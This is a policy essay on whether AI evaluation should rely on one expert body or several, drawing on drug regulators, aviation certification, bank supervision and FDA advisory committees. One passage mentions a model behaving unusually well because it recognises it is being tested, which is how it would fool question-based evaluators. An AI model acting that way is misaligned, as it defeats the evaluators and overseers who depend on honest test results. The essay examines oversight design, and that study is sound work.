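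The EMA's medicines committee recommended refusal in December 2021. Its members thought the trials conflicted, that nobody had established a link between clearing plaques and patients getting better, and that brain swelling and bleeding were a concern. Biogen withdrew its European application the following spring and dropped the drug in 2024, saying it wanted to spend the money on other treatments. This commercial decision does not show which regulator was right.

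The disagreement over lecanemab was narrower. In a trial of about 1,800 people, the drug slowed decline by 0.45 points on an 18-point scale over 18 months. The FDA gave it full approval in July 2023. A year later the EMA's committee recommended refusal, because its members thought such a small benefit did not outweigh the risk of brain swelling and bleeding. The company asked for a re-examination, and in November 2024 the committee recommended approval for a smaller group that excluded people with two copies of the ApoE4 gene variant, who face the highest risk. Among patients on the drug, 8.9% of this smaller group had brain swelling, compared with 12.6% in the whole trial.

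Both agencies accepted that lecanemab worked a little and sometimes caused harm. They disagreed about how much harm was acceptable for that benefit, and in which patients. That judgement depends partly on values. The EMA has two teams assess each new drug, and it still changed its conclusion within four months. A small country that adopted either agency's decision would also have adopted that agency's view of how much risk Alzheimer's patients should take.

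It would also matter which agency the country's rules required it to follow. The 13 Latin American and Caribbean regulators that accept reliance trust both the FDA and the EMA. If approval by either is enough, the more permissive agency decides, because a company with one approval and one refusal can present the approval. The United Arab Emirates approved aducanumab in October 2021, while the EMA was still reviewing it, although the country may have made its own assessment.

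Suppose two agencies each wrongly approve 10% of bad drugs and wrongly refuse 10% of good ones, and their errors are independent. A country that accepts approval by either agency will let in 19% of the bad drugs and refuse 1% of the good ones. If it requires approval by both, it will let in 1% of the bad drugs and refuse 19% of the good ones. A government that accepted a favourable report from any one of several AI institutes would face the same trade-off, and developers would learn to go first to the institute most likely to give one.

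### The FDA's troubles in 2025 and 2026

Reliance on one agency becomes riskier if that agency gets worse. In March 2025 the US health department announced it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA, but said it would spare drug reviewers. By November, according to Axios' *The FDA's self-fulfilling prophecy trap*, critics were saying the agency rushed decisions, applied its standards inconsistently and risked its status as the world's most respected drug regulator. The FDA's top drug regulator had just left amid allegations of misconduct, which he denied. A health department spokesman replied that no previous FDA had been as innovative in so short a time or as open with the public.

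The complaints continued into 2026. In the opinion piece *Trust in the FDA is collapsing*, Sonnenfeld, Ranney and colleagues (2026) criticised abrupt reversals over Moderna's flu vaccine and the treatment of several drugs for rare diseases. Some companies said the FDA had changed its requirements after they had designed trials to meet them. By July an acting commissioner had begun to revisit several disputed decisions.

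If the FDA approves a drug too hastily, twelve of the Latin American and Caribbean regulators could pass the mistake on to their own patients, assuming their rules have not changed since 2020. If it wrongly refuses a drug, the company can usually seek EMA approval and use that instead, so patients elsewhere may only have to wait longer. Most of the cases Sonnenfeld and colleagues discuss are refusals or delays, so they are less alarming for a relying country than the headline suggests.

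All of this is about what could happen. Neither Axios nor Sonnenfeld and colleagues give an example of a foreign regulator that has stopped relying on the FDA, or of a harmful approval that spread abroad because of the FDA's staff losses.

The clearest documented change should make it easier for other regulators to rely on the FDA. On 17 November 2026 the FDA (2026) announced a programme to give companies its detailed reviews, with minimal redactions, to pass to regulators abroad. The programme began on 30 October with lenacapavir, a drug for preventing and treating HIV, and so far covers only certain products for the US government's overseas AIDS programme. The FDA plans to extend it to all novel drugs in January 2027. Regulators with enough staff will be able to check the FDA's reasoning more closely, but in its announcement the FDA presents the reviews mainly as a way for other regulators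 to avoid doing their own.

Even regulators that had lost confidence in the FDA might be slow to stop relying on it. Many countries name their trusted agencies in laws or decrees, and Peru needed a new decree in 2019 to add Austria to its list. Trust between agencies also tends to outlast the reasons for it. Parwani, Perehudoff and de Ruijter (2025), in *Trust Beyond Borders*, argue that European agencies build "technocratic trust" among poorer countries' regulators through years of training, shared work and technical help. New staff can inherit this trust as an organisational habit, without any experience of the trusted agency. A government that named AISI in its AI rules could also be slow to stop relying on it if the institute lost its best testers.

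Detecting any change will require figures from before 2025. In South Africa, Danks and colleagues found that 36 of the 50 new-medicine applications with foreign clinical reports included a report from the EMA, and only one included a report from the FDA. Someone who first saw those numbers in 2026 might conclude that South Africa had stopped using FDA reports, when it had hardly used them before. Companies supply the reports, so the pattern may depend more on which documents they could easily obtain than on whom the regulator trusted.

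For the same reason, a rise in the use of FDA reports after January 2027 would not prove that confidence had recovered. It would be more informative to compare how many questions relying regulators ask about FDA-reviewed and EMA-reviewed drugs. A regulator that has begun to doubt the FDA can start asking questions long before anyone changes the law that lists the FDA as trusted.

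## Is a second expert body worth its cost?

If a British minister lost faith in AISI, no other public body in the UK could do the same work, whereas a country that loses faith in the FDA can turn to the EMA. Creating a second British body would mean paying two teams to test the same models, which most finance ministries would consider wasteful.

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau argued that governments are too quick to call duplication waste. He described a flight that landed safely with a faulty rudder because the pilot could steer with other parts of the aircraft. He wrote that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system", and he thought public agencies should have backups too.

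Landau borrowed the mathematics from John von Neumann, who had shown that engineers can build a reliable machine from unreliable components. Landau says that reliability grows geometrically as redundancy grows arithmetically, in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post on military procurement. Jonathan Bendor's example, quoted on the blog Farnam Street, is a car with several brake circuits. If each circuit fails independently one time in ten, two fail together one time in 100, and three one time in 1,000.

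Duplication can also reveal mistakes. Landau wrote that nobody could detect errors in an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts", according to Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021). The blog's 2022 post gives the example of rocket launches. The US military was paying an average of more than $400 million per launch, and it became clear how much it had been overpaying only when SpaceX offered a launch for under $100 million.

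*The arrogance of optimism* (Landau and Chisholm, 1988) describes what happens to organisations that remove all redundancy. Chrysler installed an assembly line that kept no stock of components. Soon afterwards, a strike idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. When AISI lost early access in September, Britain was in a similar position, with no other institute's findings to use. But the White House's request would probably have shut out a second British institute too.

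### What independence requires

Bendor's arithmetic works only if the circuits fail independently. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, a study of redundancy in aviation, describes how a backup failed along with the main computer on the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 in 1996. The guidance computer produced a number too large for it to handle, shut down, and passed control to its backup. The backup was identical and shut down for the same reason a few milliseconds later. A NASA paper, *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, gives the general rule that no amount of redundancy can make a system fail less often than common causes make it fail.

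For a second AI evaluator to be reasonably independent of the first, it would need:

- its own agreement with the developer for access to the model
- its own tests, written before its staff see the other evaluator's
- staff with different training and former employers
- money that the first evaluator and the developers do not control

Separate access is the hardest of these to arrange because one government can block several evaluators at once. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in mid-October whether the unpublished American testing framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. An American second evaluator would avoid that problem, but it would depend on the same government as the NSA and CAISI.

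Separate tests can miss the same problems. Downer explains that engineers sometimes ask isolated teams to design the same component, hoping the designs will fail in different ways. If the teams share a professional culture and are given the problem in the same terms, they tend to produce similar designs. Experiments suggest that different designs are safer than identical ones but less safe than fully independent ones would be.

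A better method is to give each team a different kind of evidence. Aircraft sometimes measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, so a blocked pressure sensor does not corrupt all three readings. One team could question the AI model while another examined its internal states and a third studied how people misused earlier versions. A model that behaved unusually well because it recognised a test would be most likely to fool the first team.

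Shared staff can undo the benefit of a second expert body. Downer mentions an airliner whose three engines failed during one flight because the same maintenance workers had refitted all the oil lines without the seals. Similarly, if two institutes hired most of their testers from the same AI company, both might leave out the same check.

Secure funding matters because a body that fears closure may avoid unwelcome findings. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, argues that government bodies are politically fragile, noting that the US AI Safety Institute lasted less than two years in its original form. Universities are not always safer, since Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. Wallsten wants a freestanding research institute with an endowment that donors cannot take back. It would cost about $12 million a year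 and have about fourteen scholars, who would study companies and governments but not test models. A testing institute would need computers, secure rooms and many more engineers.

### Paired assessors and the 737 MAX

The EMA builds a second assessment into its ordinary work. For each new drug, its medicines committee appoints two of its members, from different countries, as rapporteur and co-rapporteur. Each has a team of assessors, usually at a national agency. Each team examines the company's data and writes its own report by about day 80. A peer reviewer then checks the reasoning in both reports, and by day 120 the whole committee agrees on one list of questions for the company. After that, the two teams work more closely together. The full assessment takes up to 210 days, not counting the time the company spends on its answers.

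The order of these steps keeps the second opinion independent. If the co-rapporteur's team read the other report first, a cascade could begin. Because the teams work at the same time, the second assessment adds labour but little delay.

However, both teams read the same company trials, so the arrangement is good at catching an assessor's errors in interpreting a trial but much worse at catching a trial that is itself misleading.

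Aviation regulators have usually shared more of the work. Under their agreements, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) each accept much of what the other has already certified. American and European regulators have sometimes disagreed, however. Downer describes how they applied an identically worded rule about separating backup wiring to the Boeing 747-400, and the Europeans read it more strictly. Boeing had to redesign the wiring late in the process, and two versions of the aircraft now exist. The redesign clearly cost Boeing money, but nobody can tell whether it prevented an accident.

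The Boeing 737 MAX is a clearer case. The FAA certified it in 2017, and foreign authorities largely accepted its decision. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

EASA grounded the aircraft after the second crash, a day before the FAA did. It then insisted on approving Boeing's changes itself. Its engineers reviewed the whole flight control system, not just the software that had caused the crashes, and its pilots flew their own tests. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again on 18 November 2020, and EASA did so 70 days later.

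The two agencies agreed on most points. But EASA let pilots switch off a false stall warning that could distract them in an emergency, temporarily banned one type of precision landing approach, and got Boeing to agree to develop an extra check on the sensors. In December 2022 the US Congress required Boeing to add a similar check, and a way to silence the warning, across the MAX fleet. EASA had therefore found improvements that the leading agency had not required, but its assessment kept the MAX on the ground in Europe for 70 more days after a grounding of 20 months.

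EASA's work came too late for the people on the two flights, but the agency could do it at short notice because it also certifies Airbus aircraft, which gives its engineers and test pilots regular practice. A second AI institute that only read the first one's reports would struggle to keep people that skilled and might be of little use in an emergency.

### The case for a single body

Few people can test advanced AI well, and dividing them between two institutes could make each less accurate than a single institute. Suppose one institute judges 90% of models correctly, whether they are safe or unsafe. If the government split its staff in two, each half might be right only 80% of the time, with errors independent of the other's. Requiring both halves to approve a model would then let through 4% of unsafe models, compared with 10% before. But it would block 36% of safe models, up from 10%.

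If half of all models were unsafe, the split would be worthwhile only if approving an unsafe model was more than about four times as bad as blocking a safe one. If one model in ten was unsafe, approving an unsafe model would have to be 39 times as bad. That may be true of models that could help someone build a biological weapon, but it is unlikely to be true of a model that drafts benefit letters.

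Relins and Birks argue for a single national body for policing because testers are scarce. Their reply to anyone who would rather spread the work among police forces, vendors and universities is that it is already spread that way. The body they propose could order new tests when a model changed and suspend permission if the evidence no longer held. They think that without such powers, forces under pressure to save money would ignore its advice.

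Publication is meant to address the danger that nobody else could judge the body's evaluations, but the proposed design makes that danger worse than it needs to be. The same body would develop the evidence, decide how much is enough, and rule on each use, so a mistake in setting that threshold would affect every decision. Parliament could have someone else set the threshold and still keep the pooled expertise.

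Security is another reason to keep the number of testers small. Downer gives a hypothetical example in which an aircraft needs only one working engine, each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The chance of disaster is 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four, because the extra engines raise the risk of an explosion by more than they lower the risk of losing all power. AI evaluators face a similar trade-off when they hold dangerous material. To test whether a model can help with biological weapons, they may need a version without safeguards, and each additional team that has one is another possible source of a leak. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, similarly argues that extra guards at nuclear sites can reduce security, for instance because any of them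 could be the thief.

Each of two bodies may also work less hard than a single body would. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) uses game theory to study when a politician should give the same task to several agencies. Duplication helps most when the agencies have different aims from the politician. If even one agency shares the politician's aims, duplication helps less, and several agencies can do worse than one because each leaves the effort to the others. By this reasoning, a government gains more from a second check on a developer's own evaluators than from a second check on AISI, whose aims are probably close to ministers'. But Ting's model is about agencies' aims and effort, and an institute that shared all of a minister's aims could still make an honest mistake.

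Developers would bear part of the cost. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues studied public-private partnerships in China and found that redundant agencies were associated with higher compliance costs for contractors, though the relationship was not linear. An AI company undergoing two evaluations would need to answer two sets of questions and arrange secure access twice. Unless the evaluations ran at the same time, the second might also finish too late to be useful.

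Finally, a single body stops companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator. Two bodies would also stop this if every model had to go to both. The EMA's arrangement works roughly this way, because the committee chooses the two assessors and the company cannot send its application only to the more lenient one.

### What two mergers can show

The best evidence on leniency comes from the European Central Bank (ECB). In November 2014 it took over direct supervision of about 120 of the euro area's largest banking groups, while national authorities kept the smaller banks. In *Supranational Supervision*, Haselmann, Singla and Vig compared ECB-supervised and nationally supervised banks that lent to the same companies. The ECB-supervised banks had to hold more capital against the same borrower. National supervisors had treated larger banks more leniently, and the move to the ECB ended that advantage.

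This supports concentrating authority, but the study also found drawbacks. The risk models of banks supervised by the ECB became less informative about their borrowers, and lending that was particularly risky moved to smaller banks. A single AI institute could have similar effects if it tested only the largest developers, because customers who wanted a model with fewer restrictions could buy one from a company it did not test.

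The ECB also re-examined risk models that national supervisors had already approved. Between 2016 and 2021 it carried out about 200 investigations at 65 banks, which raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12%. At the basic 8% requirement, the banks needed another €22 billion of capital. Some of the increase may reflect stricter standards rather than mistakes by the banks. But if the original approvals were too generous, as the German study of banks' own estimates suggests, the ECB was acting as a second assessor, and its success supports having a second body at least as strongly as it supports having only one.

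At many American banks with state charters, state and federal examiners take turns, which provides a fresh look without doing the work twice. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* to compare the two on the same banks under the same rules, and found that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often. State examiners partly undid this by raising ratings more often. Two AI evaluators could also take turns with a developer's successive models. Comparisons between the evaluators would be less precise than in banking, because a new model can differ from the last one much more than a bank changes in a year.

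Concentration took a different form in France. Until the end of 2024, its nuclear regulator made decisions about reactors and a separate institute did most of the technical assessment, so the institute was the expert body and the regulator the relying body. The institute had about 1,700 staff, more than three times as many as the regulator. Parliament rejected a merger in 2023 but approved one in 2024, and the combined authority opened on 1 January 2025. The government wanted quicker decisions as it prepared to build new reactors. Opponents, including many of the institute's staff, feared that experts would find it harder to contradict decision-makers who employed them.

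Both sides had a point. The merger gave the regulator its own experts, so the people who decide should find it easier to understand and question a technical opinion. But it also removed an outside source of advice. Before the merger, anyone could see when the regulator went against the institute's published opinion. French law now requires the authority to keep the staff who assess a case distinct from those who prepare the decision, but both groups have the same management.

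The authority is less than two years old, and serious nuclear accidents are too rare to judge it by. Faster decisions would be ambiguous evidence, since they could mean that experts and decision-makers cooperate better or that the experts challenge decisions less. Researchers could instead count how often the experts recommend something stricter in their published opinions than the authority finally decides. If that became much rarer after 2025, researchers would need to find out whether decision-makers were listening more or experts were objecting less.

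### Outside assessors for the NSA's tests

The Federation of American Scientists' policy paper *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026) interprets US Executive Order 14409 as giving the NSA's Director two jobs from the start: setting the cyber threshold and deciding which models meet it. The paper argues that without outside validation, nobody with the right technical skills is in a position to catch errors.

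The paper proposes that the Department of War appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) explains that these centres are run by contractors but depend on federal support and have long-term relationships with their sponsoring agencies. This arrangement is supposed to help them recruit scientists and give objective advice. The Federation's candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

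These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from the developers whose models they assessed. The Federation accepts that another step would take time and resources but considers this manageable. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services, after outside assessors have examined a provider's security.

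The centres would be much less independent of the NSA than of the developers. The NSA is part of the Department of War, which sponsors the centres on the Federation's list, and the NSA itself sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses that the paper names. A centre might be reluctant to say that a benchmark written by its largest customer is bad. The Congressional Research Service presents the long-term tie to a sponsor as a source of expertise and objectivity, and it may well be, but a centre also has a reason to avoid displeasing a sponsor whose support it could lose.

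The value of a second assessment depends largely on what the assessors would do. If they only reran the NSA's benchmark, they could catch a faulty run or a misread score, but not a threshold set in the wrong place, because they would be applying the same threshold. To catch that, they would need to design some tests of their own and report whether models just below the threshold could do serious damage. Someone other than the NSA would also need to read the report. If the agency settled its own disagreements with a centre, the second assessment might change nothing. Sending such disagreements to the National Cyber Director and the congressional intelligence committees would make them harder to ignore and would not make any secrets public.

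A centre outside the Department of War would be more independent. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* separately proposes a new federally funded centre at the Department of Commerce, partly to advance the measurement and evaluation of AI. The paper argues that it could recruit from the same pools as industry, which would ease the government's shortage of talent. The centre would take longer to set up than a contract with an existing laboratory and would compete with CAISI for testers.

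### Cheaper second opinions

Governments can buy a second assessment without building a second institute. The options differ in what they cost and how much protection they give:

| Form | Extra cost | Delay | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second full institute | About £66 million a year at AISI's size | Small if both test at once | High if access, tests, staff and funding are separate |
| Existing federally funded centres | Moderate, since staff and secure sites exist | One more step before a decision | High from developers, low from the Department of War |
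| Jointly run tests | Low | Small | Low, unless each team records its findings first |
| Random repeat tests | Moderate, since a team must be on call | None for most models | Depends on who repeats the tests |
| Reserve team in each relying body | Low for each, high in total | Small | High on local use, low on dangerous capabilities |

Joint testing is the quickest to arrange. In 2024 the British and American institutes worked together on tests of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Partners can share secure equipment and specialist knowledge, and the developer takes part in only one exercise. But if the teams discuss early results, one can adopt the other's mistake. Under the EMA's rule, each team would write down and date its conclusion before seeing the other's, which would prevent much of this problem with almost no extra work.

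Random repeats work more like a tax audit. Suppose an institute tests 30 models and gets three wrong, and a second team repeats six of the 30 tests at random. Even if the second team catches every error in those six, it has a 50% chance of finding at least one of the three errors, and a 20% chance of finding the error on one particular dangerous model. Random repeats are therefore a poor defence against a single disaster. They are better at showing over several years how often an institute makes mistakes, and they give its staff a reason to be careful with every model, because the staff don't know which tests will be repeated.

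A reserve team would give each department a few people who could question the institute's report and test the model on the department's own work. AISI's budget comes to about £660,000 per member of technical staff, including computing and other costs. At that rate, a team of five would cost £3.3 million a year, and teams in 20 departments would cost £66 million, about the same as AISI's entire budget. Small teams could spend far less on computing, so these estimates are probably too high. But the departments would still need to hire 100 capable people, competing with AISI, AI companies and each other. Such teams make most sense in departments that use AI for decisions about people's money, health or freedom.

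To limit the expense, Landau and Chisholm recommend asking independent experts to look for failures that would ruin a whole programme, then adding backups at those points. In AI oversight, a full second assessment would be most useful where a mistake would be catastrophic, hard to reverse and unlikely to show up in ordinary use. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons meet all three conditions. A second assessment would be less useful for tests of how well a model summarises documents, because users will soon notice the errors.

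For Britain, this could mean a second team of about 25 technical staff outside AISI's department, with its own agreements with developers. At AISI's average cost, it would need £16.5 million a year. When a model is close to a dangerous threshold, as a few are, the team could assess it at the same time as AISI. It could spend the rest of its time repeating randomly chosen assessments, which would keep its staff in practice.

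If a wrong judgement about such a model would cost £10 billion, the team would pay for itself by preventing one roughly every 600 years. No study could measure an effect that small, so ministers would have to decide based on cases like the 737 MAX. The calculation also assumes that somebody acts on the team's warning. Neither AISI nor the second team could stop a release, so if a developer ignored both, the public would have paid for two correct reports without being protected from the dangerous model.

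## How can less expert outsiders check a more expert body?

Most of the ministers, MPs and judges who read reports on AI model tests could not repeat the tests, however many teams ran them. They can still ask for reasons, demand answers, track the experts' record and set deadlines, and some of these tools require no knowledge of AI. The best-measured check of this kind is the FDA's system of outside advisory committees.

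### How often the FDA follows its advisers

An FDA advisory committee is a panel of doctors, statisticians and other specialists from outside the agency. Its members read a briefing document and listen to the company and FDA staff at a public meeting that usually lasts a day. They then vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, though the FDA does not have to follow the vote. Committee members may know the disease better than the FDA's reviewers, but the reviewers have spent months with the full data.

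*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval et al., 2023) examined 409 advisory committee meetings held from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's later actions matched 262 of the 298 votes compared, or 88%.

| Committee's vote | Votes | FDA action matched |
|---|---|---|
| For a first approval | 147 | 142 (97%) |
| Against a first approval | 60 | 40 (67%) |
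| For a new use of an approved drug | 36 | 33 (92%) |
| Against a new use | 21 | 18 (86%) |
| On withdrawals and safety actions | 34 | 29 (85%) |

The FDA therefore almost always approved a new drug that its advisers liked, and it also approved a third of those they voted against.

These figures don't show how much the committees influenced the FDA. Of the 207 votes on first approvals, 71% were favourable, and the FDA approved 78% of the drugs. If the agency had ignored the votes and approved 78% of the drugs at random, it would still have agreed with its advisers 62% of the time. It actually agreed 88% of the time, but the advisers and the FDA's staff were judging the same trials, so they would often have agreed anyway. Since FDA staff publish their assessment before a meeting, researchers could look for cases where the staff leaned one way, the committee voted the other way, and the agency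 followed the committee.

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross earlier found that the FDA and its advisers agreed only 78% of the time, across 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015. Their study covered medical devices as well as drugs, and found more disagreement about safety actions than about approvals. The FDA was stricter than its advisers in about three-quarters of the disagreements. In the later study, the FDA was more lenient in 23 of the 31 disagreements about approvals.

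Timing may explain part of this. Suppose a committee supports a drug, but the FDA makes the company fix its factory first and approves the drug two years later. A researcher who checks after one year will record a disagreement, while one who checks after five will record an agreement. After a negative vote, waiting can turn agreement into disagreement, because the company may run another trial and win approval. Daval and colleagues followed decisions until November 2022. Craven (2023) reports in *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says* that, according to them, many approvals after negative votes came years later, perhaps because of new evidence, so the FDA had not necessarily overruled the committees.

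Craven also quotes a commentary by Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher, who thinks the FDA's real question to its committees is "What is preventing this drug from being approved right now?" Kanter does not object if the public wants fast access and accepts the risk, but she does if the question reflects the drug industry's influence. The voting figures fit either explanation.

### The FDA decides when to ask

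Advisory committees reviewed 55% of the new drugs that the FDA approved in 2010. The share was 59% in 2011 but had fallen to 6% by 2021, as Craven (2022) reports in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*. The FDA can therefore keep a high rate of agreement with its advisers while rarely consulting them.

US law requires the FDA either to refer a completely new drug to a committee or to summarise its reasons for not doing so. In the earlier study that Craven describes, Daval and colleagues found these reasons too broad to show what the FDA's criteria were. They want the agency to publish specific criteria so that outsiders could check each decision against them, which would take very little expertise. For example, if the criteria required every drug with conflicting trials to go to a committee, a journalist could find any that had not been referred.

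The FDA also writes the questions its advisory committees vote on. In November 2020 it asked one committee whether a single favourable trial could be the main evidence that aducanumab, the Alzheimer's drug, worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes. The FDA then approved the drug because it cleared amyloid plaques, a reason the committee had not voted on. Three members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, directs the research programme where Daval carried out both studies, so the programme is not neutral in this dispute.

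The vote may have mattered more outside the FDA. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited its coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials. The committee had no power over Medicare, but its vote had put specialists' doubts on the public record before anyone had to decide whether to pay for the drug.

In 2025 George Tidmarsh, then the FDA's top drug regulator, said that the agency wanted to stop convening advisory committees on individual drugs, partly because it had begun publishing its rejection letters. The agency's leaders in 2026 have the same discretion over how often to convene these committees. Published rejection letters would not replace a committee in a case like aducanumab, which the FDA approved.

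### Published reasons and a duty to answer

When a body publishes its reasons and data, people who understand them can check its decisions for everyone else, provided such people exist and can see the evidence they need. But publication can help people game a test, as the Federal Reserve feared when it kept its stress-test models secret.

British MPs are now arguing with Anthropic about the evidence behind METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up the company's research. They asked for the report without Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused on 4 December 2026, again citing the risk of helping other developers. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepts that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

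The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter with the same title. Byrne (2026) argues that a reason not to publish something is not a reason to refuse to show it to MPs in confidence, and asks for a copy by 11 December. The argument is sound, and Byrne needed no knowledge of AI to make it. If Anthropic agrees, though, eleven MPs will have a document full of evidence that even METR found open to several interpretations. They would probably need a specialist adviser with no ties to METR or Anthropic.

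Outsiders can check an expert body more easily if it has a duty to answer objections. They only have to find one good objection and judge whether the reply addresses it. The FDA usually does not explain why it disagrees with a negative vote by its advisers, but after the aducanumab approval its staff wrote a "response and rebuttal" in the drug's medical review. Daval and colleagues, quoted in Craven's 2022 article, suggest that the FDA treat this as a prototype. A reader who can't assess the statistics can still notice if the FDA answered, say, only three of the advisers' four objections.

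A body can comply with a duty to review its proposals without conceding anything. Under EU law, the Commission must review a proposal if national parliaments holding a third of the allotted votes object within eight weeks that it belongs at national level. Rost describes the first case, in 2012, when twelve parliaments challenged a proposed regulation on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew it, but said it did so because governments did not support it, not because the parliaments were right. The objectors' votes probably mattered more than the quality of their arguments.

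### Scoring predictions

If an expert body states its judgements as probabilities of events that anyone can observe, outsiders can score them. The usual measure is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an institute gives an 80% chance that users will publicly break a model's safeguards within 30 days. The institute scores 0.04 if they do and 0.64 if they don't. Somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25.

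The score rewards honesty. If the true chance is q, the average score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. An institute that exaggerates to get attention, or plays a danger down to keep a developer friendly, will do worse in the long run.

Some of AISI's work would suit published forecasts that outsiders can check. In a September statement to Parliament, the minister for AI cited AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, with the newest models exceeding the trend (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). If the trend continues, models will manage tasks about 5.3 times as long after a year. AISI could publish a range for next year's figure, and an MP could check it with simple arithmetic. However, AISI would also be measuring the outcome, so another evaluator should do the measuring.

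Like other track records, scores are of little use for judging forecasts of rare disasters. If an event has a one-in-1,000 chance, a forecaster who says it can't happen and one who gives it a 1% chance get nearly the same average score, 0.0010 and about 0.0011. An institute could also earn an excellent score by choosing easy questions, so someone else should write the questions.

### Dissent inside the expert body

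The people best placed to find an expert body's mistakes usually work there. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an employee who disagrees with a technical decision can file a "differing professional opinion". Managers appoint a small panel of people who did not work on the decision, including one chosen from names the employee suggests. The panel writes a report, a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal. The NRC can publish the file if the employee consents.

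Michael Peck, formerly the senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this procedure in 2013. He argued that newly studied faults nearby could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that the plant should shut until its owner showed it was safe. The NRC rejected his argument in 2014 and published the dispute. Readers who knew no seismology could then compare two experts' arguments instead of relying on a single official report.

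*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a similar channel for dissent in a hypothetical American government project to build human-level AI. The channel would have to resolve each dispute, not just record it, and a surrogate could argue the case to keep the dissenter anonymous. Anonymity would be difficult at AISI, where perhaps three of the 100 or so technical staff know enough about a given test to criticise it.

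AISI's staff are civil servants, so they can already take some complaints to the independent Civil Service Commission. But the commission deals with breaches of the Civil Service Code, such as dishonesty, and an honest disagreement about whether a test is too easy would not normally be a breach.

Outsiders need little technical skill to use a procedure for recording staff dissent, since they can count the dissents and ask what happened to each one. A low count is ambiguous because staff may agree with the body's decisions or be afraid to object. No such procedure helps with an error that everyone in the body shares.

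### Courts after *Loper Bright*

American judges routinely review expert agencies without being experts themselves. In *Loper Bright* (2024), herring fishermen challenged a rule that made them pay for government observers on their boats. Under a 1984 precedent, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court overruled that precedent, so judges must now decide for themselves what a law means, although they may still give an agency's experience some weight.

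*Loper Bright* changed how judges review technical findings much less than how they review legal interpretations. Judges still ask mainly whether the agency considered the important evidence and explained its decision reasonably. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, and *Loper Bright* did not overturn that case. Most claims about what an AI model could do next year would be predictions of this kind.

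The restraint is sensible because judges can make basic technical mistakes. The day before *Loper Bright*, the Court published an air pollution judgment that repeatedly referred to nitrous oxide (laughing gas) when it meant nitrogen oxides, and it had to issue a correction. A judge who makes that mistake can still decide competently whether Congress gave an agency power over either gas.

Courts can act only if someone has a legal decision to challenge. A developer fined by the European Commission under the AI Act can ask the EU's court to cancel or reduce the fine. AISI's reports are not legally binding, so a British court has little to overturn. The American threshold for covered frontier models would also be hard to challenge, since developers volunteer for the scheme, the tests are secret, and executive orders usually state that they create no enforceable rights.

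### Audits, expiry dates and narrow mandates

Auditors can use an institute's records to check whether it tested the version it named, kept its logs, and got the approvals its own rules require. This takes patience more than machine learning expertise, but it fails if the institute follows rules that are wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse would add a specialised internal audit and keep the team that estimates risks separate from the people managing them.

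Outsiders need even less skill to enforce an expiry date, because if a finding lapses after six months, nobody has to prove that it is out of date. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every five months, it grows 2.3-fold before a six-month finding expires and 28-fold before a two-year finding does. The oldest example in Rost's paper is the Roman dictator, who received emergency powers for at most six months. Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days in 458 BC, having dealt with a military crisis.

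Rost thinks this worked because other Romans could enforce the limit, and points out that modern emergency powers have often outlasted their emergencies. An AI finding could also outlast its intended term. By the time a ministry's permission to use a model expires, thousands of claimants may depend on the model, and an official who knows of no problems with it will probably renew the permission.

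A narrow mandate would let an expert body report what a system does but not decide what risk is acceptable. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, takes this position. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) recommends that the government make decisions about risk and be accountable to Parliament for them. The first gap it lists in Britain's rules is that nobody has defined acceptable harms or risk thresholds. Until someone does, AISI's staff will have to use their own thresholds whenever they call a finding serious.

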